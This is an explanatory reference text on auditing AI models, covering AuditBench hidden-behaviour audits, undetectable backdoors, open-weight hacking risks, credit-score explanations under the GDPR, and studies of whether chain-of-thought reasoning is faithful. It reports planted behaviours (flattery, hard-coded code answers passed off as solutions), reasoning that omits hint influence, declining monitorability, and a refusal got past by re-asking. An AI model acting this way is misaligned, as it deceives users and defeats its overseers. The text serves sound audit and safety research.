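AuditBench is the broadest test so far of how much such tools help. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion weights, and gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering users, favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and passing off hard-coded answers as solutions to programming problems. Asking the models about these behaviours rarely revealed them.

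An AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model and wrote ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The agent succeeded if any guess was right. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text outside the chat format, from prompts by a helper model | 58.0% |
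| The model writes the user's side of the conversation, from prompts by a helper model | 53.2% |
| The model continues an answer that someone else began, from prompts by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Shifting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Only the last tool in the table needs white-box access, and it made the agent perform worse. The agent often got the model to report faults it didn't have, then wasted time investigating them. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five white-box tools in all. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models to audit, made almost no difference on a second group, and lowered the rate by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points on the other two.

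The white-box tools did help with some behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs by chatting alone. It succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed activity related to regulation and criticism of government, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activity in words. But it succeeded in 15 with two of the black-box tools.

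This result is limited evidence against the view that auditors need white-box access, because the white-box tools tested were for reading or altering internal activity. None used gradients to search for failures or trained the model further, and those are the white-box methods with the clearest advantage in principle. The best black-box tools also need control over the format of the input, which anyone with the weights has but a chat window doesn't offer. An auditor who can only use the public chatbot is therefore closer to 35.5% than to 58%.

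The agent also used its tools poorly. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text, it never did so unless a helper model generated the prompts. For the model that hard-coded its answers, the sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when it was new, so a stronger investigator would probably learn more from the same evidence.

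On the other hand, the white-box tools may have done better in this test than they would in practice. The researchers put each behaviour into its model through narrow fine-tuning, which tends to leave clear traces in the model's activity. Behaviours that develop gradually over months of ordinary training may be harder to detect. For now, an auditor with the weights and limited time should probably start with varied black-box tests, then use the white-box tools to investigate anything suspicious.

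### A limit on inspection

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, inspecting a model's weights cannot rule out every planted behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for simple networks with one hidden layer, even when the auditor has full access to the weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a version for a restricted class of deeper networks, in which even unlimited computing power would barely help an inspector tell a tampered model from an untampered one. The later paper also mentions an extension to language models, but it depends on cryptographic tools that are far too slow for practical use.

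A cryptographic assumption is a belief that nobody can solve a certain kind of problem in a reasonable time, and it may be wrong. One of the two white-box results by Goldwasser and colleagues relies on such an assumption about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers rely on the same family of problems, and Anthropic published several results about these problems in November 2026.

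The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reviews Anthropic's results. The most prominent is a way for a quantum computer to attack some problems on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity that makes encryption more efficient. Against the current standards, the attack would need vastly more computation than the best older attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the case that unstructured lattices, which the work on planted behaviours relies on, are secure.

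A few days later, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have withheld the details, so outsiders can't check exactly which assumptions have failed. They say the findings don't affect the American post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. As of early December 2026, the lattice assumption behind the limit still stands. If it failed, the damage to encryption would be severe, but auditors might then be able to detect this kind of tampering.

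Inspection can't provide certainty, but it may still help against an ordinary fault or a careless attempt to plant one. Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss disabling a planted behaviour without finding it, for example by adding random noise to every input. That works only if whoever adds the noise knows roughly how large a change in the input triggers the behaviour.

### Traces of the training data

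A model that has memorised a passage will often continue it when given the opening. Someone with black-box access has to ask repeatedly and hope that the passage appears. Someone with the weights can calculate exactly how likely it is. For a passage of 50 tokens, the probability that the model writes all of it is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

where each p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. If every token has a probability of 0.9, P is about one in 200, and a patient user of a chatbot could get the passage. If every token has a probability of 0.7, P is about one in 56 million, so nobody would ever see it by asking. Yet that is enormously more likely than chance. For a passage of ordinary prose that the model has never seen, the probabilities might average around 0.1, which gives P = 10⁻⁵⁰. A model can therefore contain much more of a book than its users would ever notice,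 and only someone who can get the probabilities of a chosen text can measure how much. Many commercial services no longer show enough probabilities for this.

A high P is good evidence that the passage was in the training data, but weaker evidence about where it came from. Thousands of web pages quote the famous lines of a novel, so a model can memorise them even if its developer never copied the book. Some text is predictable enough to have a high P without being in the data, such as a standard software licence with a new name in it. A high P for a long run of unremarkable sentences from the middle of the book is much more convincing. If P is low, the book may still have been in the training data, because models don't memorise most of it.

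Outsiders can sometimes learn what kind of data a model was trained on even when they can't recover the text itself. One of the AuditBench models gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting. But when it had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training data had contained many such users. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model that had it and 14 of 16 on another.

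Weights from before and after training can show more. In the original loan network, which had no hidden neurons, each borrower in the data moves the two weights in proportion to that borrower's two inputs. Model 1 started at (1, 0) and ended at (1.5, 0.5), so both weights rose by 0.5. An auditor with both versions could correctly guess that income and job time always went together in the data. But she couldn't tell how many borrowers there were, or rule out that some broke the pattern in opposite ways and cancelled each other out.

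This method needs the starting weights. For pretraining, those are random numbers that developers seldom publish, but for later training they are the weights of the base model, which some developers release. So outsiders have a better chance of learning about the small datasets that turned a model into an assistant than about the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. Minder and colleagues took advantage of this in their comparisons of activity, which could reveal some models' fine-tuning data.

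### Why membership tests are weak proof

Often an author only wants to know whether her book was in the training data. A membership test looks for signs that a model was trained on a particular document. The simplest one checks whether the model predicts the document's words better than expected, but it is hard to estimate how well the model would predict them if it hadn't been trained on the document.

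The best comparison would be a copy of the model trained without her book, but training one would cost too much. Testers instead compare the book with documents that they know were not in the training data, usually because they date from after training ended. But newer documents also mention new people and events, which the model predicts badly. A test can therefore appear to show that the book was in the training data when it has only detected the difference in dates.

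False alarms are also a problem when most of the texts being tested weren't in the training data. Suppose a developer trained on 100 of a collection of 10,000 novels, and a test correctly flags 60% of those 100 but also flags 5% of the rest. It flags 60 novels that were in the data and 495 that weren't, so a flagged novel has only about a one in nine chance of having been used, which makes the test poor evidence for any single author. The test can still show that a developer used a large part of the collection, if the false-alarm rate is known, because errors on individual books average out over thousands of them.

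Even a correct result may not tell the author whether the model was trained on her novel, because a model trained on long reviews and fan discussions of the novel may also predict its text unusually well. The developer's list of training documents would answer the question directly, if she could trust it.

### Whether one model descends from another

Weights are better evidence of which model a developer started from. Companies sometimes build on someone else's open-weight model, and the licence may require them to acknowledge it. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, whereas two models trained from different random seeds have practically unrelated weights. The simplest test is to calculate the correlation between the two models' weights, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. For two unrelated lists of a million random numbers, the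 correlation will almost always be within 0.003 of zero, so a correlation of 0.9 is implausible as a coincidence.

The test can miss a real relationship, for the same reason that the two-neuron network was hard to read. Someone can reorder the neurons and rescale the weights without changing what the model does, and the two lists will no longer match. To allow for this, a more careful tester first pairs up the neurons that respond to the same inputs. Enough further training can also blur the resemblance. And if a developer trains a new network on another model's answers, the new one can pick up much of the older one's behaviour without sharing any of its weights, so comparing weights won't reveal the copying.

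Even when a test finds two models similar, either might have come from the other, or both from a common ancestor. The weights alone may not show which model came first, but dated checkpoints usually would.

A developer can also prepare proof of ownership in advance. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a way to train a network so that only the developer knows a secret about it. Once the developer reveals the secret, anyone can check it by running two inputs through the model. In its basic form the proof works only once, because anyone who has seen the secret can repeat it. The method applies to networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training, and developers don't normally build language models that way.

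### A release cannot be undone

Developers can allow all of these audits without publishing the weights, because an auditor can run the calculations without taking away a copy. Publishing the weights permanently gives everyone the same abilities as the auditor.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several good reasons to release a model's weights. People can run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a specific task, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research also needs the weights.

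A company that keeps its weights private can respond to misuse by blocking accounts, adding a filter or withdrawing the model. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of this to the copies other people have. People with copies can also train away the model's refusals, which takes far less data and computation than training the model did. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes the same point about loss of control, and argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points.

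The most worrying evidence that a downloaded model could be misused is about hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The researchers gave the model security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. The model found ways to exploit the flaws for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

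Open-weight models can also be cheap to run. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The harm a release can do depends partly on how good the model is compared with closed models. Researchers usually express this gap as the time since a closed model first reached the same score.

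| Source | What it measured | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 4–7 months |

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model in early December. It scored 337 on the index that Raschka used, and the best public closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Open-weight models lagged closed ones by only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. The lag then grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model, so measuring it right after a release makes open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they usually are.

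The general figures may also be too small. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model, on purpose or by accident, for questions that anyone can download, and developers of open-weight models may do so more. The comparisons also leave out models that companies haven't released, which may be well ahead of their public ones.

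For hacking, AISI thought the gap had narrowed since most of 2025, when it was six to ten months. Epoch AI's later figure of six to seven months suggests that it hasn't kept narrowing, though the two used different tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) took a less alarming view of GLM-5.2, judging that it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. That is compatible with a gap of only months, because models now improve a lot in that time. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models from April 2026, and it warned that its figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will catch up with those. It treats the gap as time for defenders to fix their systems before anyone can download equally capable models without safeguards.

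### What a rival learns

A rival that gets a model's weights can sell the model the same day, if the licence allows it or the rival ignores the licence. It can also fine-tune the model for its own customers at a small fraction of the original training cost.

The weights are much less useful for building the next model. They come with the exact architecture, but they don't show how the developer filtered and mixed the data or which experiments failed. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs. If that is right, a rival with the weights would have the result of those runs but would still have to repeat most of the remaining computing.

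There are two partial exceptions, though the rival won't learn from either how to make something better than the model it copied. It can train its own network on the model's answers. It could do this through a paid service as well, but with the weights it gets the probability of every possible next token, and the owner can't cut it off. It can also continue training from the weights instead of starting from random numbers, as the Marin team did when it moved its half-trained model into a new architecture.

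The commercial value of the weights also falls quickly. By Raschka's measure, in November 2026 anyone could download a model that matched the best closed model of early September. A company that loses control of its weights may therefore lose only a few months' advantage over its rivals. People who misuse the weights can benefit for longer, because an old model that can break into unpatched computers remains dangerous as long as people use those computers.

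## High-level explanations

Most people affected by a model will never examine its weights. They get a high-level explanation, which describes in ordinary language or simplified form what the developer wants the model to do, how it works or why it gave an output. At least five different things are called "explanations", and evidence against one may not count against another. A bank with a neural network for loan decisions and a customer-service chatbot might offer all five.

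| Kind of explanation | Example | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Document about the model | "In our test, the network wrongly refused 4% of good borrowers." | Someone repeats the test on the same borrowers and gets 9% |
| Statement of intended behaviour | "The chatbot should warn customers about loans they can't afford." | The training code rewards the chatbot for every loan it sells |
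| Reason for one decision | "We refused you because you are new in your job." | The network refuses the same application with a longer time in the job |
| The model's own written reasoning | "Her savings are small, so I advise against the loan." | The advice changes with her postcode, which the reasoning never mentions |
| Researchers' account of the internals | "This neuron detects people with high incomes and new jobs." | Switching the neuron off makes no difference to those people's scores |

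Documents about a model include model cards and system cards. System cards are longer and usually cover the safety tests of a whole product. Both mostly report measurements, which an outsider with the same test can check. An accurate card can still mislead readers, for example if a bank never tested its network on people with high incomes and new jobs.

Statements of intended behaviour are the hardest to refute. If a bank's chatbot recommends a ruinous loan, the bank can reply that it intended something else and the training failed. Only evidence of what the bank was trying to do, such as the training objective or internal messages, can contradict that reply. The statement is still useful, because without it a customer can't tell whether the chatbot malfunctioned or followed the bank's policy.

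The other three kinds are claims about what caused an output, and a claim of this kind can be convincing and wrong.

### Plausible and faithful reasons

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the reader, and faithful if it matches what produced the output. Readers can usually judge only whether it is plausible.

Suppose a woman with a low income and a new job applies for a loan. Both versions of the loan network from the start of this reference refuse her with a total of −2. The bank writes that she has not been in her job long enough. This explanation fits the decision, since everyone in the training data with a new job defaulted, and both versions count her short time in the job against her.

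| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for income and job time | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Her application | −2, refuse | −2, refuse |
| Same income, long in the job | −1, refuse | +1, approve |
| High income, new in the job | +1, approve | −1, refuse |

If the bank uses Model 2, the letter is faithful. If it uses Model 1, she could stay in the job for five years, reapply and be refused again, even though a better-paid job would have got her the loan immediately. The letter is the same in both cases, so she can't tell from it which model the bank uses.

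*Position* (2026) describes a version of this test for language models that write out their reasoning. The tester changes the factors described as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. The paper also suggests training models to pass such tests. That might make their reasoning more faithful, though a model could learn to be consistent only about the kinds of factors testers tend to change.

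Changing one fact at a time can also lead to the wrong conclusion. If both weights were 1, a longer time in the job or a higher income alone would raise the woman's total only to 0. The bank approves only totals above zero, so it would refuse her after either change but approve her after both. Someone who tested each change separately could wrongly conclude that neither fact mattered.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

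The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a false explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had found her not creditworthy.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people in her position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to provide it. The company had already told her her score and that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it replied that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court decided that this information did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score.

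The decision was final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, considered that the company had done enough, although it had provided no new information since the decision. CK sued the city, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert listed her personal data, the formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also give her the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

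The Vienna court had good reason to want a check. CK was told that her credit was very good, but the profile behind the refusal had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The explanation was neither plausible nor faithful. The court worried that the right to an explanation would be useless if a company could give incorrect information, and it asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that a company must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data, even if the system is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand their own case from either.

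To see why, suppose a credit agency uses the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.04·age − 0.9·area − 1.2))

where area is 1 for certain postcodes and 0 for all others, and the phone company requires a score of at least 0.4. A 30-year-old in one of those postcodes scores 0.29. Few people who received this formula could work out what had gone wrong. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Here, the agency could write that she would have scored 0.5 at an address outside those postcodes, or passed at her own address from the age of 43. She could then object that her neighbours' debts shouldn't count against her. She still wouldn't know why the agency gave so much weight to postcodes, which is a question about its data and its objective.

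A company can't refuse to explain just by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law denied access, as a general rule, when it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court found that law incompatible with the GDPR.

The ruling gives CK less help with checking the explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether information is "meaningful" only if she can establish that it is accurate. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list. It pointed to her separate right to see her own data, including the credit profile, and required the company to explain why the profile differed from the result it had told her. Seeing the profile would expose a contradiction this blatant, but not whether the company had applied the same rule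 to her as to everyone else, which the other people's scores were meant to show.

The press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says the Court doesn't settle the dispute itself, so the Vienna court had to apply the ruling to CK's case. Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers to make companies aware of the right to information about credit scoring.

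### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

No short formula describes a language model, but developers can disclose its written reasoning as a high-level explanation. That reasoning can be unfaithful. Google found that an accidental penalty during training caused a model's written reasoning to stop including the shortcuts it used.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a precise definition. In faithful reasoning, information passes from the prompt to the reasoning and from there to the answer, without a shortcut. The paper breaks this down into three conditions:

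- Sufficiency: the reasoning determines the answer, so someone who reads it can predict what the model will answer.
- Completeness: the reasoning includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Suppose the chatbot advises against a loan because of the customer's postcode, but its written reasoning mentions only her savings. The reasoning is sufficient, since any reader would predict the advice from it, but it is incomplete because it omits the postcode. If the chatbot gives the same advice after someone rewrites the part about savings, that part isn't necessary either, and the model was probably rationalising an answer it had already reached.

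Many experiments test completeness by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one of the answers. If the hint changes the model's answer, the tester checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. In a 2025 experiment of this kind by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its cases, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. The models acknowledged hints based on a user's opinion in only 53.9% of cases, so a chatbot's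 explanation may not reveal that it is just agreeing with the user.

These percentages are rough. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The experiment also covers only causes the tester planted, and nobody knows whether models' explanations mention causes no one thought to look for as often.

Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. He takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress mention of it in their answers. The gap may not show suppression, because answers are usually short and nobody had asked the models to list their influences. A customer who sees only the answer will still miss most of the acknowledgements.

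Other experiments test whether a model needs its written reasoning by planting an error in it. A model working out the cost of 17 tickets at €24 plus a €92 fee might write that the tickets cost €408 and the total is €500. The tester changes 408 to 418 and lets the model continue. If it now answers €510, it used the written step. If it still answers €500, it got the total some other way. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses planted errors to study when written reasoning affects the answer, and argues that this depends on the task's difficulty.

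*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier findings that fit that view. A model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. In other cases it can be "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. This is a problem for people who want to contest a decision. A language model can judge a simple loan application without writing anything down, so its stated reasons for refusing one are probably less reliable than its working on a hard maths problem.

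Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning shows. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improve the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can improve the second. They call their measures of both abilities imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

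The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its tests of frontier models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. The accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), says this matters now because developers can't yet guarantee that their agents will behave as intended, and one of the recent incidents happened during the institute's own testing.

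Monitoring is easier than explaining, though. A developer watching for a plan to break into a computer only needs some sign of the plan to appear in the reasoning. The same text can therefore be useful as a warning system even if it doesn't give a refused applicant the actual reason she needs.

### How much accounts of a model's internals capture

Researchers can study a model's internal activity and describe what they find in simplified form, without relying on the model's own words. They can judge such a description by its fidelity, which is how often it correctly predicts what the model does. But fidelity depends heavily on which cases they test.

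Suppose that 9,900 of the bank's 10,000 applicants are either high on both income and job time or low on both, and the other 100 are high on one and low on the other. Someone summarises Model 2 as "it approves people with high incomes", but the model relies mainly on job time. The summary is therefore right about all 9,900 and wrong about all 100, who are the people most likely to dispute a decision. Its fidelity is 99%, but this would fall to 50% if the tester gave equal weight to the four possible combinations of income and job time.

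Nobody can test a language model on all possible inputs or even sample them evenly, so any measure of how much of its behaviour an explanation captures would depend on which texts the researchers chose. Researchers can better test a single claim by intervening on the model's activity. If they have correctly labelled a pattern of activity "criticism of government", suppressing it should make the model less critical of government without changing its cooking advice.

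The white-box tools in AuditBench gave the investigating agent good leads on some hidden behaviours but made little difference overall. For now, accounts of a language model's internals are more useful for suggesting what to test than for explaining the model's behaviour as a whole.

### What explanations reveal to a rival

A faithful explanation contains information about the model, so it can help a rival copy it. For the simplest models a single explanation can be enough. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

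f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

A common way to explain a score is to give its gradient with respect to the input. For a linear model this is

∇f(x) = w

whoever the applicant is. If the bank uses Model 1 and gives one applicant the exact gradient, it gives her 1.5 and 0.5, which is the whole model. A rival who sees only scores needs about one query for each weight.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. Take the network

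f(x) = 2·max(0, x₁) − 3·max(0, x₂)

Each of the network's two neurons is either on or off, and the gradient changes only when one of them switches. At the input (1, −1) only the first neuron is on, and the gradient is (2, 0). At (1, 1) both are on, and the gradient is (2, −3). A rival who sees the gradient change knows that a neuron switched somewhere between the two inputs. The rival can find where by repeatedly halving the distance, then subtract the gradient on one side of the switch from the gradient on the other. This gives (0, −3), the second neuron's contribution. The rival can't yet tell whether the neuron switched on or off there, but can find out from a few ordinary scores.

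With gradients, the number of queries this takes grows in proportion to h log h for a network with h hidden neurons, regardless of the number of inputs. Without gradients, it grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs times h. For a network with 1,000 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, that is roughly 460 queries versus 100,000, leaving aside constant factors. The proof assumes that no neuron's incoming weights are a combination of the others', so it doesn't cover the two-neuron loan network in the last section, whose neurons are mirror images of each other.

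Milli and colleagues had no such proof for deeper networks, so they trained copies to match the original's gradients as well as its outputs. A copy of a small network that recognises handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 queries without them. For two larger image networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold. Gradients helped very little when the researchers used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11, so keeping the architecture secret may offer some protection. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do, offered almost no protection.

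Later work has confirmed that explanations can reduce the number of queries needed to copy larger image networks, though the number can still be large. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, a copy reached 81% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs after 2.5 million queries with gradients, compared with 20 million without. A company would probably notice either number of queries. The review's thirteen studies of model copying cover tables of data, images and graphs, so they provide little evidence of what explanations reveal about a large language model.

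The explanation that the Court of Justice suggested can also leak a model. Researchers call it a counterfactual, because it describes what would have had to be different. Suppose income and job time can take any value, and the bank tells the woman who has −1 for both how to reach the threshold with the smallest combined change. Under Model 1, she needs 1.2 more for income and 0.4 more for job time. That brings her to 0.2 and −0.6, where the model gives 1.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0. The changes have the same three-to-one ratio as the weights. A rival who knows that the model is linear can predict its decisions from that ratio and the point where she reaches the threshold.

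Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that used 1,000 queries with counterfactuals to copy a model trained on census data. The copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time. Other researchers used counterfactuals to recover decision trees exactly. Someone refused a phone contract gets only one letter, so the risk is much greater for a website that lets anyone try as many applications as they like. A company can add noise to its counterfactuals to make copying harder, but this also tends to make them less useful to honest applicants.

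An explanation can reveal a person's private data as well as information about the model. Some companies explain a person's score by dividing it into contributions from each fact about them. In a linear model, a fact's contribution is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. Suppose the weight for income is 1.5 and the average is 0. Anyone who knows both numbers and sees a contribution of −1.5 in someone's letter can work out that her income was −1. Oksuz and colleagues report that researchers reconstructed private inputs in a similar way from explanations produced by commercial services at Google, Microsoft and IBM.

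The simpler a model is, the easier it is to explain faithfully, but the more of it the explanation reveals. With a language model, the written reasoning is probably more valuable to a rival, which can train its own model on the steps of a solution as well as the answer. A model card or a statement of intended behaviour usually gives away very little.

### Whether a summary is enough

People like CK are arguably better served by a clear summary than by any raw artefact. CK needed to know, in time to object, which facts had counted against her and what would have changed the result. She would have had to hire someone to interpret a formula, and a language model's weights would have been useless to her. A company can also send hundreds of pages of technical documents and claim to have been completely open without making its decision understandable. The Court's reasoning supports this view, since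 people can't properly contest a decision until they understand the reasons for it.

The objection to relying on a summary is that its writer can make mistakes or lie, and only the raw artefacts can reveal this. CK's own case is the best evidence. The summary she received described her credit as very good, although she had been refused a €10 contract. Most false summaries will be harder to spot. For example, the applicant refused by Model 1 would have no reason to doubt a polite letter about her new job.

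Somebody does have to be able to check, but a check requires less than the reply suggests. A consumer organisation could test the letter about the new job by submitting the same application with a longer time in the job. It wouldn't need the weights, as long as the bank ran the same model for the test as for real customers. Other claims need more information to check. Confirming that postcodes play no part in a decision requires at least the list of inputs, and checking a published error rate requires the test data.

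Someone other than the person who gets the summary can check it. Under the ruling, CK gets an explanation she can understand, while the authority or court can see the formula even if it is a trade secret. This removes much of the conflict between the two positions, but it depends on an official with the time and expertise to check the formula. The Vienna court had to appoint an expert just to find out what to ask for, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years after CK first won.

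## The full development record compared with the weights alone

An official who checks a company's explanation of its model has to compare it with something. The company could hand over the model's weights, or it could hand over the development record, which is the training data, code, settings and training history taken together. People who want the record can argue as follows:

1. Anyone with the record and enough computing power can train the model again and get its weights.
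2. Nobody can work out the record from the weights.
3. Therefore the record contains at least as much information as the weights.

The logic is sound. Let H be an amount of information in bits, R the record and W the weights. If R determines W, then

H(R) = H(W) + H(R | W)

where the last term is whatever someone with the weights still doesn't know about the record. That term can't be negative, so H(R) is at least as large as H(W).

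The claim about retraining is almost trivial if the record includes checkpoints, because the last checkpoint is nearly the finished model. The claim needs testing only for a record without weights.

### Whether a rerun gives the same weights

Anyone with the data, code, settings and seed for the bank's two-weight loan network can retrain it and get exactly the same two weights. Retraining a large model from the same kind of record usually doesn't reproduce its weights exactly, because of rounding.

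The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because it rounds after each addition. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that a graphics processor splits a long sum into thousands of parts and combines them in a pattern that depends on the hardware. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so a difference in the final digit can grow.

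*Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) measured how far repeated training runs can diverge in small networks that choose investments. The runs used the same seed on the same device and started from identical weights, yet their returns on test data, relative to a benchmark, ranged from −83.1% to +306.7%. That covers 70% of the range across a hundred different seeds. Returns exaggerate the difference between the networks, since nearly identical portfolios can earn very different amounts, but an investor who relied on a rerun to predict the original's results would have been badly misled.

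Language models show the same problem. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model twice more from the same seed, data and code. The copies' refusal patterns correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.985 for models that shared one pretraining run and 0.814 for models from different seeds.

A rerun therefore produces a similar but not identical model, which might approve the applicant with a high income and a new job even though the bank's model refused her.

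Developers can prevent this. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the right settings can make training repeatable on one kind of hardware with one version of the software, but generally not across different processors or versions. Donaghy and colleagues went further by fixing the order of every sum. They used this method to train Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, and anyone can repeat a step of its pretraining on different hardware and get exactly the same bits. Training took about five times as long as with ordinary software. Partly for that reason, they used only 400 billion tokens, a tenth as many as for the comparable Olmo 2 model, and Open-1B does worse on benchmarks.

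The developer has to fix the order in which processors add numbers before training starts. If the original run let them use whatever order was fastest, nobody knows what that order was, and an auditor can't recover it afterward.

### What a rerun costs

A common rule puts the number of operations in a training run at 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D, here, is the number of tokens. For each token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition on the way to the output, and in about four more operations when the computer works out the gradients. For a model with 7 billion weights and 6 trillion tokens, that gives

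6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ operations

A modern graphics processor performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so the run takes about 175,000 processor-hours, which cost $350,000 at $2 an hour.

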